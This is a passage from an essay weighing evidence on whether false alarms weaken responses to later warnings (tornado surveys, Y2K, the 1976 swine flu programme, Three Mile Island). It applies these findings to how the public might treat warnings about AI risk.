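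Yet people had little idea what the false alarm ratio was. When asked to rate how frequent false alarms were in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict people's ratings, and the ratings did not predict whether people acted. In Breznitz's theory, false alarms affect behaviour by damaging credibility, so it is odd that behaviour followed a record people do not seem to have noticed. They may have had a sense of it without being able to put a number on it.

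Other differences between the counties could also explain the result. The 804 people lived in just 17 places, so the study compares at most 17 false-alarm ratios. The response rate was 11%, and 31% of the people interviewed were over 65, compared with an average of 13% in the counties. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" about the finding.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found evidence that trust links false alarms to weaker responses to later warnings. An early version of the study, presented in 2013, used an internet survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. People who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Perceptions of error partly reflected the errors people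 had experienced. But the survey measured perceived errors, trust and intended responses at the same time, all by self-report. Someone who distrusts the government in general might call its warnings inaccurate for that reason, which would produce much the same survey results.

The largest set of surveys found no link between how often tornado warnings in a county were false alarms and whether people there reported taking action after a past warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned 4,162 people in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016 and kept 4,049 of the responses. On average, participants estimated that 39% of the warnings in their area were false alarms. The true average for their counties was 87% to 88%, and nearly a third of participants lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm. The actual ratio did not predict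 participants' estimates either.

People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought alerts were more accurate. These two beliefs were almost unrelated, although we would expect people who think false alarms are common to rate alerts as less accurate. Perhaps people who follow tornadoes closely notice both the successes and the failures, or some participants may choose high numbers whatever the question. Lim and colleagues call the finding counterintuitive and acknowledge that an earlier study of students in Nebraska found the reverse.

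Their result for the actual ratio is harder to dismiss. Judging by the standard errors they report, a ten-point rise in the ratio could have lowered the odds of action by about 3% at most in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, far less than the 18% in the study by Trainor and colleagues. Some of the gap may come from noise, which makes a real effect look smaller. The average participant's county had received about 13 warnings in five years, so a single tornado could move its ratio by eight points. Participants were also recalling events that might have happened long before. Even so, a large cry-wolf effect in the Southeast should have been at least partly detectable among 4,000 people.

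Lim and colleagues also found that when a warning turned out to be a false alarm, participants reported much more relief and gratitude than they had felt during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. Another response, chosen by 55%, was to look for more information before deciding what to do, which can be as dangerous as not believing the warning when a tornado is minutes away.

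### Hurricanes and floods

Studies of slower hazards have mostly found no cry-wolf effect. In 1996 officials ordered evacuations in South Carolina for two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Barnes summarises a study by Dow and Cutter, who asked South Carolinians about these evacuations and found that the false alarms had not made them unwilling to evacuate again. They said they would decide about the next storm by weighing their own circumstances and several sources of weather information, including the official order. People have time to do this because forecasters can track a hurricane for days.

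Barnes's own survey covered 419 people who lived in or beside floodplains in Denver. When asked if one or two false alarms or close calls would make them trust later warnings less, 77% said no, and 78% wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms. However, only 16.5% of the people who were sent the questionnaire returned it, and it is easier to say you would trust another warning than to act on it. One or two false alarms is also fewer than people in tornado-prone areas typically experience.

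Barnes mentions an earlier finding that false alarms did not lessen emergency managers' own confidence, but that the managers believed the public's confidence would suffer. If forecasters and officials overestimate the cry-wolf effect in this way, they may hold back warnings that people would have welcomed.

### What counts as a false alarm

To the National Weather Service, a false alarm is a warning during which no tornado touched down in the warned area. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe one in their own words, the answers varied widely:

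| What people meant by "false alarm" | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning of something that then did not happen as predicted | 41% |
| A warning without good cause, such as a mistaken sighting or a lie | 35% |
| Did not know, or gave an unclear answer | 9% |
| A siren test or a fault in the system | 7% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6% |
| There is no such thing as a false alarm | 2% |

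About three quarters therefore volunteered a view on whether the warning had been justified, something the official ratio does not measure. Someone who counts only unjustified warnings could live in a county with a ratio of 80% and truthfully report hardly any false alarms. This may explain much of the gap between the official ratios and people's estimates. The timing of the interviews may also explain some of it, since most of the 17 events included a real tornado.

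Warnings that officially count as correct can also look like false alarms to the people who receive them. Cho and Kurdzo calculate that tornado warnings since October 2007 have covered 967 square kilometres on average. A typical tornado in the second-weakest of the six strength categories damages about a third of a square kilometre, or roughly 1/2,800 of that area. Nearly everyone who shelters during a correct warning will therefore find their street undamaged. The weather service does not tell the public which warnings it has classed as false alarms. Residents of a county with a false alarm ratio of 70% may have had almost the same experience as residents of one with 90%, and they probably could not tell the difference.

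The studies also measured different outcomes. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, Ripberger and colleagues asked people about a hypothetical warning, and Barnes asked about confidence. A person can lose some confidence in warnings and still go down to the basement. But Trainor and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both used official county false-alarm ratios and asked about real behaviour, so differences in definition cannot explain why their results disagree.

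### Repeated false alarms in an experiment

An experiment can avoid the problem of differences between places, because researchers randomly choose who receives the bad forecasts. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment with 2,000 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants played ten "seasons". In each season they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose all of them if the climate turned extreme. They saw a forecast with a stated probability, which came with a warning if the chance of an extreme season was 60% or more, and then said how much they would pay for full protection. For nine seasons one group received accurate forecasts, another received too many warnings, and a third received too few. Extreme seasons were equally common in all three groups. In the tenth season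 everyone received an accurate forecast, so any difference in what they paid had to come from their earlier experience:

| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

The people who had received too many warnings offered 25 points less after a warning, a drop of about 8%. This cry-wolf effect was small, and the probability stated in the forecast influenced offers more. But the effect lasted, and false alarms in the first three seasons affected offers about as much as those in the last three.

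The third group offered the most, which is surprising because its members received few warnings and most of those were wrong. About 13% of their seasons brought a false alarm and 3% a correct warning, which gives a false-alarm ratio of about 81%, compared with about 58% in the group with too many warnings. If the ratio alone drove the cry-wolf effect, the third group should have been the most sceptical. But disaster had struck without warning in nearly half of their seasons, and they seem to have concluded that the forecasts understated the danger.

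Misses evidently made these people more cautious. Ripberger and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who believed the weather service missed more tornadoes trusted it less, and so were less likely to say they would act. The two findings may be compatible, because a miss could make people trust the forecaster less but also take the danger more seriously. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people can protect themselves without a forecast, as those in the experiment always could by buying protection.

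The experiment was a game with a few pounds at stake, which is very different from hearing a siren at night. Participants also received a probability, which real warnings often omit. Earlier experiments by LeClerc and Joslyn suggest that stating a probability reduces the effect of false alarms. The experiment is good evidence that the cry-wolf effect exists, but much weaker evidence of how large it is in other settings.

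### Near misses

When Lim and colleagues asked participants why they had not acted on a warning, 459 chose the answer that they had not believed the alert was accurate. Almost twice as many, 868, chose the answer that a previous experience had indicated they were not in danger. These participants may not have doubted the forecasters, but they expected to be safe because they had been safe before.

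Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decisions under risk, have investigated this kind of reasoning about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. One of their examples is the space shuttle. Insulating foam broke off during many launches and struck shuttles without destroying one, and NASA managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. In 2003, a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew.

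In experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley gave people decisions about evacuating for a hurricane, taking a cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Some people read about an earlier near miss, presented as a disaster that had not occurred. They judged the danger lower and took more risk than people who had not read about a near miss. When the description stressed how close the disaster had come, this effect disappeared or reversed, and people took more precautions. For example, a homeowner whose house survives a storm may decide that it is sturdy, but if she learns that a falling tree missed the roof by a metre, she may call a tree surgeon.

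People can reasonably relax a little after a near miss. Suppose a town thinks its new flood wall is equally likely to be a kind that fails in 10% of big storms or a kind that fails in 50%, and so puts the chance of failure in the next big storm at 30%. If the wall survives that storm, the chance that it is the better kind rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%, and the estimated chance of failure in the next one falls to about 24%. But if engineers find that the water stopped just short of the top, the estimate should probably go up instead. People go wrong when they count the survival but ignore how it came about. When they already know the odds well, as with a hazard that has a long record, one lucky escape should hardly change their estimate.

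Differences in how people remember near misses may also help reconcile some of the warning studies. A street can be undamaged because a tornado passed two miles away or because the storm never produced one. A resident could remember the tornado that missed as a false alarm, as proof that the house is safe, or as a narrow escape, and could become more or less cautious as a result. None of the tornado surveys recorded how people interpreted these events.

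### What may be different about AI

A tornado warning has a set area and expiry time, so anyone can check it within the hour, but warnings of an AI catastrophe seldom have an expiry date. Breznitz told participants that the shock was cancelled, but nobody can announce that AI has turned out to be safe. People will decide for themselves how long to wait before calling such a warning a false alarm, and those who doubted it from the start will probably wait the least.

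Tornado warnings also come from a single agency with a long record, and Ripberger and colleagues measured trust in that agency. Warnings about AI come from researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians, who predict different things. If one of them wrongly predicts mass unemployment by a certain year, the public might discount only that person, or might discount everyone who has called AI dangerous, including people who never mentioned jobs. The tornado studies don't show which is more likely, because everyone in them got warnings from the same agency.

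About a quarter of tornado warnings are followed by a tornado, which gives the weather service regular chances to show that it was right. People who warn of human extinction have no such chances. They could gain credibility from smaller harms they had predicted, or even from harms nobody predicted, if people reacted as the third group did in the British experiment. But participants in that experiment knew that every extreme season was the same kind of event. To react the same way to AI, the public would have to see a limited accident and a possible catastrophe as parts of one danger, and experts disagree about whether they are.

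Disagreement among experts may also affect how people classify a warning that does not come true. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed forgave a false alarm if there had been good reason for the warning. Prominent experts often say there is no good reason for an AI warning when it is given, so more people may see a failed prediction as a mistake or a lie. It is unclear whether they would then ignore the next warning, since people's definitions of a false alarm did not reliably predict what they did about tornadoes.

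People in tornado country are also used to warnings. Lim told Nautilus that their reactions may not show how people would respond to an alarm about something unprecedented, such as a dam failure. Carnation, Washington, a small town below a dam, had eight false alarms in four years. In the first, in July 2020, a siren and a recorded voice told residents that the dam had failed, and many tried to flee. In later alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but the director of the senior centre said the false alarms had left it better prepared. Reactions were also mixed after Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018, which officials took 38 minutes to correct. At least one person told researchers that he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said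 they would be readier to take precautions next time. The evidence from Carnation is a handful of interviews, and the alarms in both places were accidents, not failed forecasts, but the two cases suggest that a rare and terrifying false alarm can affect people more strongly than a routine one.

Responding to a warning about AI would also differ from responding to a tornado warning. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, and each household can decide to do it on its own. Most precautions against an AI catastrophe would be far more expensive, and governments and companies would have to keep them up for years while nothing visibly went wrong. People who would still take shelter after ten false alarms might not vote to continue an expensive policy after ten such years.

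## What do people conclude when a predicted disaster does not come?

When a precaution can remove the danger itself and the predicted disaster does not come, either the precaution worked or there was never much to fear. People still disagree about which of these explains why the worldwide computer failures predicted for the year 2000 did not happen. A false tornado alarm does not raise this question, because nobody thinks that sheltering in the basement stopped the tornado.

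### The Y2K fault

For decades programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. This worked until a calculation involved a year after 1999. A program that calculates a child's age by subtracting the birth year from the current year gets 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999, but 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. At Berlin's German Opera, payroll software treated children born in 1995 as 95-year-olds and denied their parents a family subsidy.

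*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes this case and many others. Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, known as Y2K. Some errors appeared years before 2000, when computers had to handle dates beyond 1999. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not process cards that expired in "00", so Visa asked banks to stop issuing those cards for a while.

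Programmers could repair a system by expanding every year to four digits, which was thorough but expensive. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and changed how the program interpreted them, for example by treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Either way, they first had to find every date in millions of lines of often undocumented code.

### What people predicted and what they spent

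People most feared the failure of embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, power stations and other equipment. If many failed at midnight, one failure might cause another until electricity, telephones and banking stopped. Some writers predicted "the end of the world as we know it", and a US Senate committee called Y2K a "worldwide collective crisis" in its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

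Official forecasts became much less alarming as the repairs progressed. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, recalled that its reports from September 1999 onward had predicted few, if any, serious disruptions. In November John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's effort, told Congress that power, telephone and financial networks would keep working, according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

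The public was divided. On 28 December, 37% of Americans thought major disruption from computer errors was likely, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate*. In an Associated Press survey that month, only 5% expected major problems, although 69% expected at least minor ones. Whether the prediction failed therefore depends on whose prediction it was. The last official forecasts for the United States were about right. Forecasts for other countries were too pessimistic, and the American and Australian governments had planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of those countries.

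Nobody knows exactly what the repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and businesses spent about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor. Companies spent some of this money on new systems they would have needed soon anyway.

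### What went wrong on the day

Hundreds of computers failed, mostly in ways that staff could quickly fix. Wind-shear alert systems at several American airports displayed error messages, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and a video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a century overdue. The Pentagon could not process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a mistake in its Y2K repair.

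The worst failure Thomas describes went unnoticed for longer. A computer system used in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, and more than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies born with the condition.

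The full number of Y2K failures is unknown, because companies and governments had little reason to publicise them. According to the US Senate Y2K committee's report *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. But large failures would have been hard to hide, and there were none on the scale that people had feared.

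### Why a quiet day proves so little

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention leaves nothing to see, so people conclude that there was no danger. A little arithmetic shows why this conclusion is a mistake. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the Y2K danger is real or imaginary. If it is real, a country that makes no repairs has a 90% chance of serious disruption, and a country that repairs its computers has a 5% chance. If it is imaginary, nothing happens in either country. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was real is:

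in the country that made repairs: (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 49%

in the country that made none: (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but the difference between the countries does not depend on their exact values. A quiet day is strong evidence that the fear was exaggerated if nobody made repairs, but it should hardly change anyone's mind after thorough repairs. So to find out whether the repairs mattered, we have to look at what happened to computers before anyone repaired them, and at places that made few repairs.

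Tests before 2000 showed that some unrepaired systems would have failed. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. These examples come from Thomas, who has an obvious interest in showing that the work was worthwhile, but a failed test is much better evidence than a consultant's forecast.

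Other tests undermined the most frightening predictions. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, had a problem with the year 2000. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts had projected that 2% to 3% of embedded chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, analysis of test results pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

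### The countries that did little

The economist John Quiggin had argued before 2000 that most of the work to prevent Y2K failures was unnecessary. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) points to countries that did far less than the United States, Britain or Australia. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of eastern Europe almost ignored the problem, and many small businesses and schools in the English-speaking countries did little about it. None of them suffered serious disruption.

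Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have waited for Y2K faults to appear and then repaired them, a policy called "fix on failure". He makes an exception for critical systems that have to run continuously. Surveys had already found that over 70% of American companies had Y2K glitches before the end of 1999, almost all unnoticed by the public, which suggests that fixing on failure often worked.

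Defenders of the repairs reply that countries such as Italy and Spain were better prepared than they looked. Their governments were less active in public, but large companies there "certainly didn't ignore Y2K", according to The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000). Thomas quotes estimates from the Cooperation Center, which divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a crude measure of how many computers it had. By these estimates, Italy spent about $97 per line, roughly half the $195 spent in the United States.

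Countries that started late could also buy the same repairs for much less. In 1996 repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2, and analysts expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies, because programmers developed tools to automate the work. Suppliers also sent corrected software to customers everywhere, including those who had never asked about Y2K. Many organisations turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

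These replies explain much of Italy's good fortune, but they do not refute Quiggin's argument. Spending ranged from $318 per telephone line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and cheaper tools are unlikely to account for all of that 159-fold difference. The Senate committee, which defended the American effort, admitted that the lack of trouble abroad was "somewhat surprising". Quiggin also asks why Australia should not have copied Italy and let others pay for the tools. That might have been a reasonable gamble for one country, but it could not have worked for every country. Analysts in 1996 also expected the price to rise, so no one could have been sure that it would fall.

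The evidence suggests that repairs to large financial, medical and industrial systems prevented real harm, but that much of the money spent on checking ordinary equipment and small businesses was probably wasted. No one knows how much was wasted. Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States seriously studied the costs and benefits afterwards, and the official reports came from the bodies that had promoted or run the work.

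Whether the spending was an overreaction at the time is a separate question. The Senate committee says that the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 justified the effort. Quiggin says that by mid-1999 the evidence clearly favoured a cheaper approach. Both could be right, since the estimated failure rate for chips fell sharply during 1999. Quiggin also explains that organisations might not have changed course because a manager who cancelled the repairs would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if anything broke, while one who continued them could credit the repairs if nothing did.

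### How relief turned into ridicule

At first, most Americans credited preparation for the small number of Y2K problems, contrary to the preparedness paradox. In a CBS News poll of 707 adults on 2 January 2000, 63% said there had been few problems because of the time and effort spent on fixing them, and 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 American adults in January 2024, 68% of respondents aged 30 and over called Y2K "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", while 14% called it "a serious problem which was effectively managed".

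The two polls are not directly comparable, so opinion may not have reversed as completely as it appears. CBS asked why little had gone wrong, whereas YouGov asked people to choose between two descriptions of the whole episode. Someone who thought the danger was real but overblown might have credited the repairs in 2000 and still chosen "exaggerated" in 2024. CBS also interviewed adults by telephone, while YouGov used an online panel that included people who were about five in 1999. The difference is so large that opinion probably did shift, though nobody can say by how much. Calling the problem "exaggerated" is also different from calling it a "hoax", and the 2024 respondents were more likely to approve than disapprove of how companies and the government had handled Y2K.

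Memories of the scare seem to have changed too. About a quarter of the people in the CBS poll said they had stocked up on food or water, but only 7% in 2024 remembered their family stockpiling supplies. A Time/CNN poll about a year before the date change found 59% of respondents concerned. In 2024, 32% said they had been concerned, while 72% remembered most other people being concerned. Differences in question wording and respondents' ages could account for some of this, but people may also remember other people's panic more easily than their own.

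In Newsday, the historian Zachary Loeb blames the belief that Y2K was a hoax on two misunderstandings: that nothing went wrong, and that the calm abroad proved the repairs unnecessary. The people who did the repairs were also in a poor position to correct that belief. In *Separating Hype from Reality*, Winter reports Koskinen's remark that the only way to become a hero would have been for half the world to stop and for someone to start it again. *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* (Uenuma, 2019) describes a programmer whose reward for a five-year project was lunch and a pen.

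Many writers think the memory of Y2K made people ignore later warnings. Thomas says people often cite Y2K to argue against heeding experts on climate change. An article in The Conversation says the same of climate change deniers and anti-vaccination activists. Michael Mandel, then chief economist of Business Week, feared people would dismiss the next looming disaster as hype. None of them offers data. People who already reject climate science may mention Y2K because it is a handy example, and would reject climate science without it. The polls measured what people believe about Y2K, but not whether that belief changed their response to anything else.

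### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

Repairing a computer that would have worked anyway wastes money, but vaccinating people against a disease that never arrives can injure them, as happened in the United States in 1976.

In January 1976, influenza broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Scientists identified a swine flu virus that they thought descended from the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 546,000 Americans. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) explains that some researchers also believed pandemics came in cycles. The virus infected roughly 200 men at the base. Apart from one or two deaths, the illness was mild, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the man who had just become director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases.

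The government decided to vaccinate almost the entire population, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. Some then developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. A few cases occur in any population, so investigators had to work out whether there were more than usual. Most concluded that there were. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a later review, gives an excess of one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 extra cases among 45 million people. It also notes that subsequent research gave inconsistent results. By December the virus had still not spread, and the government stopped the programme.

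Whether vaccination was worth that risk depended on the chance of a pandemic. David Sencer and Donald Millar, who had helped to lead the programme, argued in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that the benefit would have far outweighed the small risk if the virus had been circulating. That is right, but by the autumn there had been no sign of the virus for months. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until another outbreak appeared. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne, who advised the government, opposed this and defends his position in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. Influenza can spread faster than a country can vaccinate, so waiting would have been risky too. Still, a danger can justify preparing a precaution well before it justifies using it, particularly if the precaution can hurt people.

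The new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg to find out what had happened. The summary of their report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), describes "a progressive loss of credibility for public health authorities". Califano's introduction recalls one immediate consequence. Officials had withheld stocks of influenza vaccine after the link with Guillain-Barré syndrome emerged, and in February 1977 he had to decide whether to release them.

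This is better evidence of lasting damage than anything on Y2K, but it does not isolate the effect of a false alarm. The programme also had delays, legal disputes and administrative troubles, and its side effects made the news. People who lost confidence in health officials may have been reacting more to the injuries than to the fact that no pandemic came. Lost credibility also does not measure how many people refused a later vaccine.

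### Averted, unrealised or imaginary

Three situations can look the same after a feared date or season passes without disaster. Telling them apart requires evidence from before the outcome or from places that did not take the precaution.

| What was true | Evidence for it | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| The precaution averted a real danger | Systems failed when tested without the precaution, or people who went without it came to harm | Card machines that rejected cards expiring in "00" |
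| The danger was real but did not materialise | The harmful process had begun, or similar ones have often led to disaster | The Fort Dix outbreak |
| The danger never existed | Careful tests found no way for the harm to occur | Most of the embedded chips that people feared would fail |

Some Y2K dangers were real and were averted, while others were imaginary, which helps explain why people have argued for so long about whether the threat was real. Generalising from experience, a programmer who fixed a bank's payment system might conclude that the repairs prevented a disaster, while a shop owner who paid a consultant to check a microwave oven might conclude that there was never any danger. In a later essay, Quiggin observes that hardly anyone has changed their mind in 25 years.

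The 1976 flu is harder to classify. The virus had spread between people at Fort Dix, so it was reasonable to fear a pandemic. But if the virus could never have spread widely outside a crowded army base, there was no real danger of one. Nobody could have known that in the spring, so under the cost-loss rule it doesn't affect whether officials decided well.

The reason a predicted disaster did not come should affect how far we trust the people who warned of it. People who identified a danger that others then removed deserve more trust next time. Those who put a danger at 5% deserve about as much as before if it did not materialise, and those who insisted on a danger that a simple test could have ruled out deserve less. Anyone who counts all three as failed predictions, whether about computers, influenza or AI, will misjudge the forecasters.

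### The 2009 pandemic and France's masks

In June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of a new H1N1 influenza virus. This time the disease did spread around the world, but it was milder than many officials had feared. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by the time the WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010. Researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the virus had killed around 280,000 people in its first year.

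Critics, including members of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, accused the WHO of exaggerating the threat. Part of the dispute was about the word "pandemic". *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that whether an outbreak counts as a pandemic depends on how far the disease spreads, not how deadly it is. Many people take the word as a forecast of mass death, so a declaration that was correct by the official definition could sound like a false alarm. Critics also pointed out that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies. In 2011, an independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the report on 1976, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, though it criticised the organisation's procedures for disclosing such ties.

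In 2009, France ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine for about 64 million people, when experts expected each person to need two. One dose was enough for most people, and fewer than one in ten got vaccinated. The government cancelled 50 million doses, and the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, was widely mocked. At the time, the state also held about a billion surgical masks and several hundred million of the more protective FFP2 masks. When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, the state had about 117 million surgical masks for adults and no FFP2 masks.

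The parliamentary inquiries of 2020 showed that the decline of the mask stockpile had more complicated causes than the ridicule of 2009. In 2013 new official guidance left employers responsible for protecting their own workers, and the state did not replace its FFP2 masks as they expired. It still had more than 700 million surgical masks in 2017, but most of that stock was removed from the count after tests in 2018 found that many of the masks no longer met the required standard. Health officials then ordered about 100 million new ones instead of rebuilding the stock to a billion, a decision that the Senate's inquiry severely criticised.

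The dates and decisions are well documented, but the idea that 2009 influenced the people who made them is mostly an inference about their motives. Officials who remembered what happened to Bachelot may well have been reluctant to ask for money to prepare for another pandemic, and the 2013 change came soon enough afterwards to make this plausible. But the public had mocked the vaccine purchases much more than the masks, and the largest fall in the stock of surgical masks came about nine years later. By then officials had an ordinary reason not to replace them, because a billion masks would have cost a lot and no pandemic was in sight.

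## When does public alarm outgrow the danger, and what does it cost?

The ridicule that followed Y2K and the 2009 pandemic may have made people less willing to pay for later precautions. Other scares left people wary for decades. After accidents at nuclear plants, several countries stopped building reactors or closed working ones, and burned more coal and gas instead. In Britain, ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, then admitted in 1996 that it had probably given people a fatal brain disease. Soon afterwards, many Britons refused to believe that genetically modified food was safe.

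### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but then stuck open while the control room instruments showed it as closed. Cooling water poured out as steam. No instrument measured the water level around the core, so the operators relied on the level in a neighbouring vessel, the pressurizer, which was nearly full. They concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

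Very little radiation escaped. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the roughly 2 million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem (a thousandth of a rem). A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural sources in the area give 100 to 125 a year. Radiation experts usually make the cautious assumption that risk stays proportional to dose, however small the dose, at a rate of about 5 cancer deaths for every 10,000 rem spread across a population. On that assumption, the accident's expected toll was:

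2,000,000 people × 0.001 rem × 0.0005 deaths per rem = 1 death

Several hundred thousand of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect one additional death. The accident probably did more harm by distressing people nearby, though most of that distress was short-lived.

Some people reject the official account. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) quotes the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who asserted in 1992 that many thousands of children had died prematurely from the fallout. His claim would require doses, or harm per unit of dose, far above the official estimates. The same work cites a more serious study, in which Penn State researchers reported a possible link between the accident and thyroid cancers in nearby counties. The study compared tumours from a few dozen patients, too few to establish a cause. Even if the link is real, the toll would be small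 compared with that of an ordinary year of air pollution from coal.

### How far opinion moved

Before the Three Mile Island accident, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points in the Harris poll. Just afterwards, they led by 1 point. According to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than forty polls, the lead recovered to 19 points by August, but opponents briefly moved ahead in the autumn, around the time a presidential commission reported on the accident. By January 1980, supporters led by 12 points. Over the whole period, the opposition gained about 7 points, a modest change for the most famous nuclear accident in American history. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts more weight on the initial drop, and its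 author infers that a limited AI accident could also move opinion quickly.

People's views on safety barely changed. A week after the accident, 67% told Harris that nuclear plants were very or somewhat safe, compared with 64% the previous October. But they lost confidence in Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, and majorities in repeated polls accused it of concealing the danger. Opinion had begun to turn before the accident. In October 1978 Harris found for the first time that a clear majority, 56% to 35%, opposed having a nuclear plant in their own community.

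Resources for the Future suggests that people interpreted the accident to fit what they already believed. Supporters of nuclear power pointed out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while opponents thought that only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses found the same two interpretations. Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World* reported that opposition to nuclear power grew considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany, and may even have fallen in France, although most of the French thought the accident was serious.

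The larger change in American opinion came later, and analysts disagree about its cause. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of polls for IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. He found that opinion was about evenly divided after Three Mile Island and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. Much of that growth coincided with the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and he found that the far worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 had little effect. The American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* instead credits Chernobyl with turning an ambivalent public into a firmly opposed one. By March 1999, 60% of Americans opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. If Rosa's explanation is right, some of the public's fear of reactors came from its fear of nuclear war.

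Public alarm about nuclear power also faded. In 2021, 57% of Americans rated the safety of nuclear plants as high and 19% as low, according to Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*. Bisconti has long-standing ties to the nuclear industry, but favorable question wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Did the accident stop American nuclear power?

Many people believe that the Three Mile Island accident stopped the construction of new nuclear reactors in the United States. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* gives the usual account, in which utilities cancelled dozens of reactors after the accident, new rules sharply raised the cost of unfinished ones, and nobody started another for most of three decades. If this is right, an accident that killed almost nobody deprived the country of a lot of clean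 electricity.

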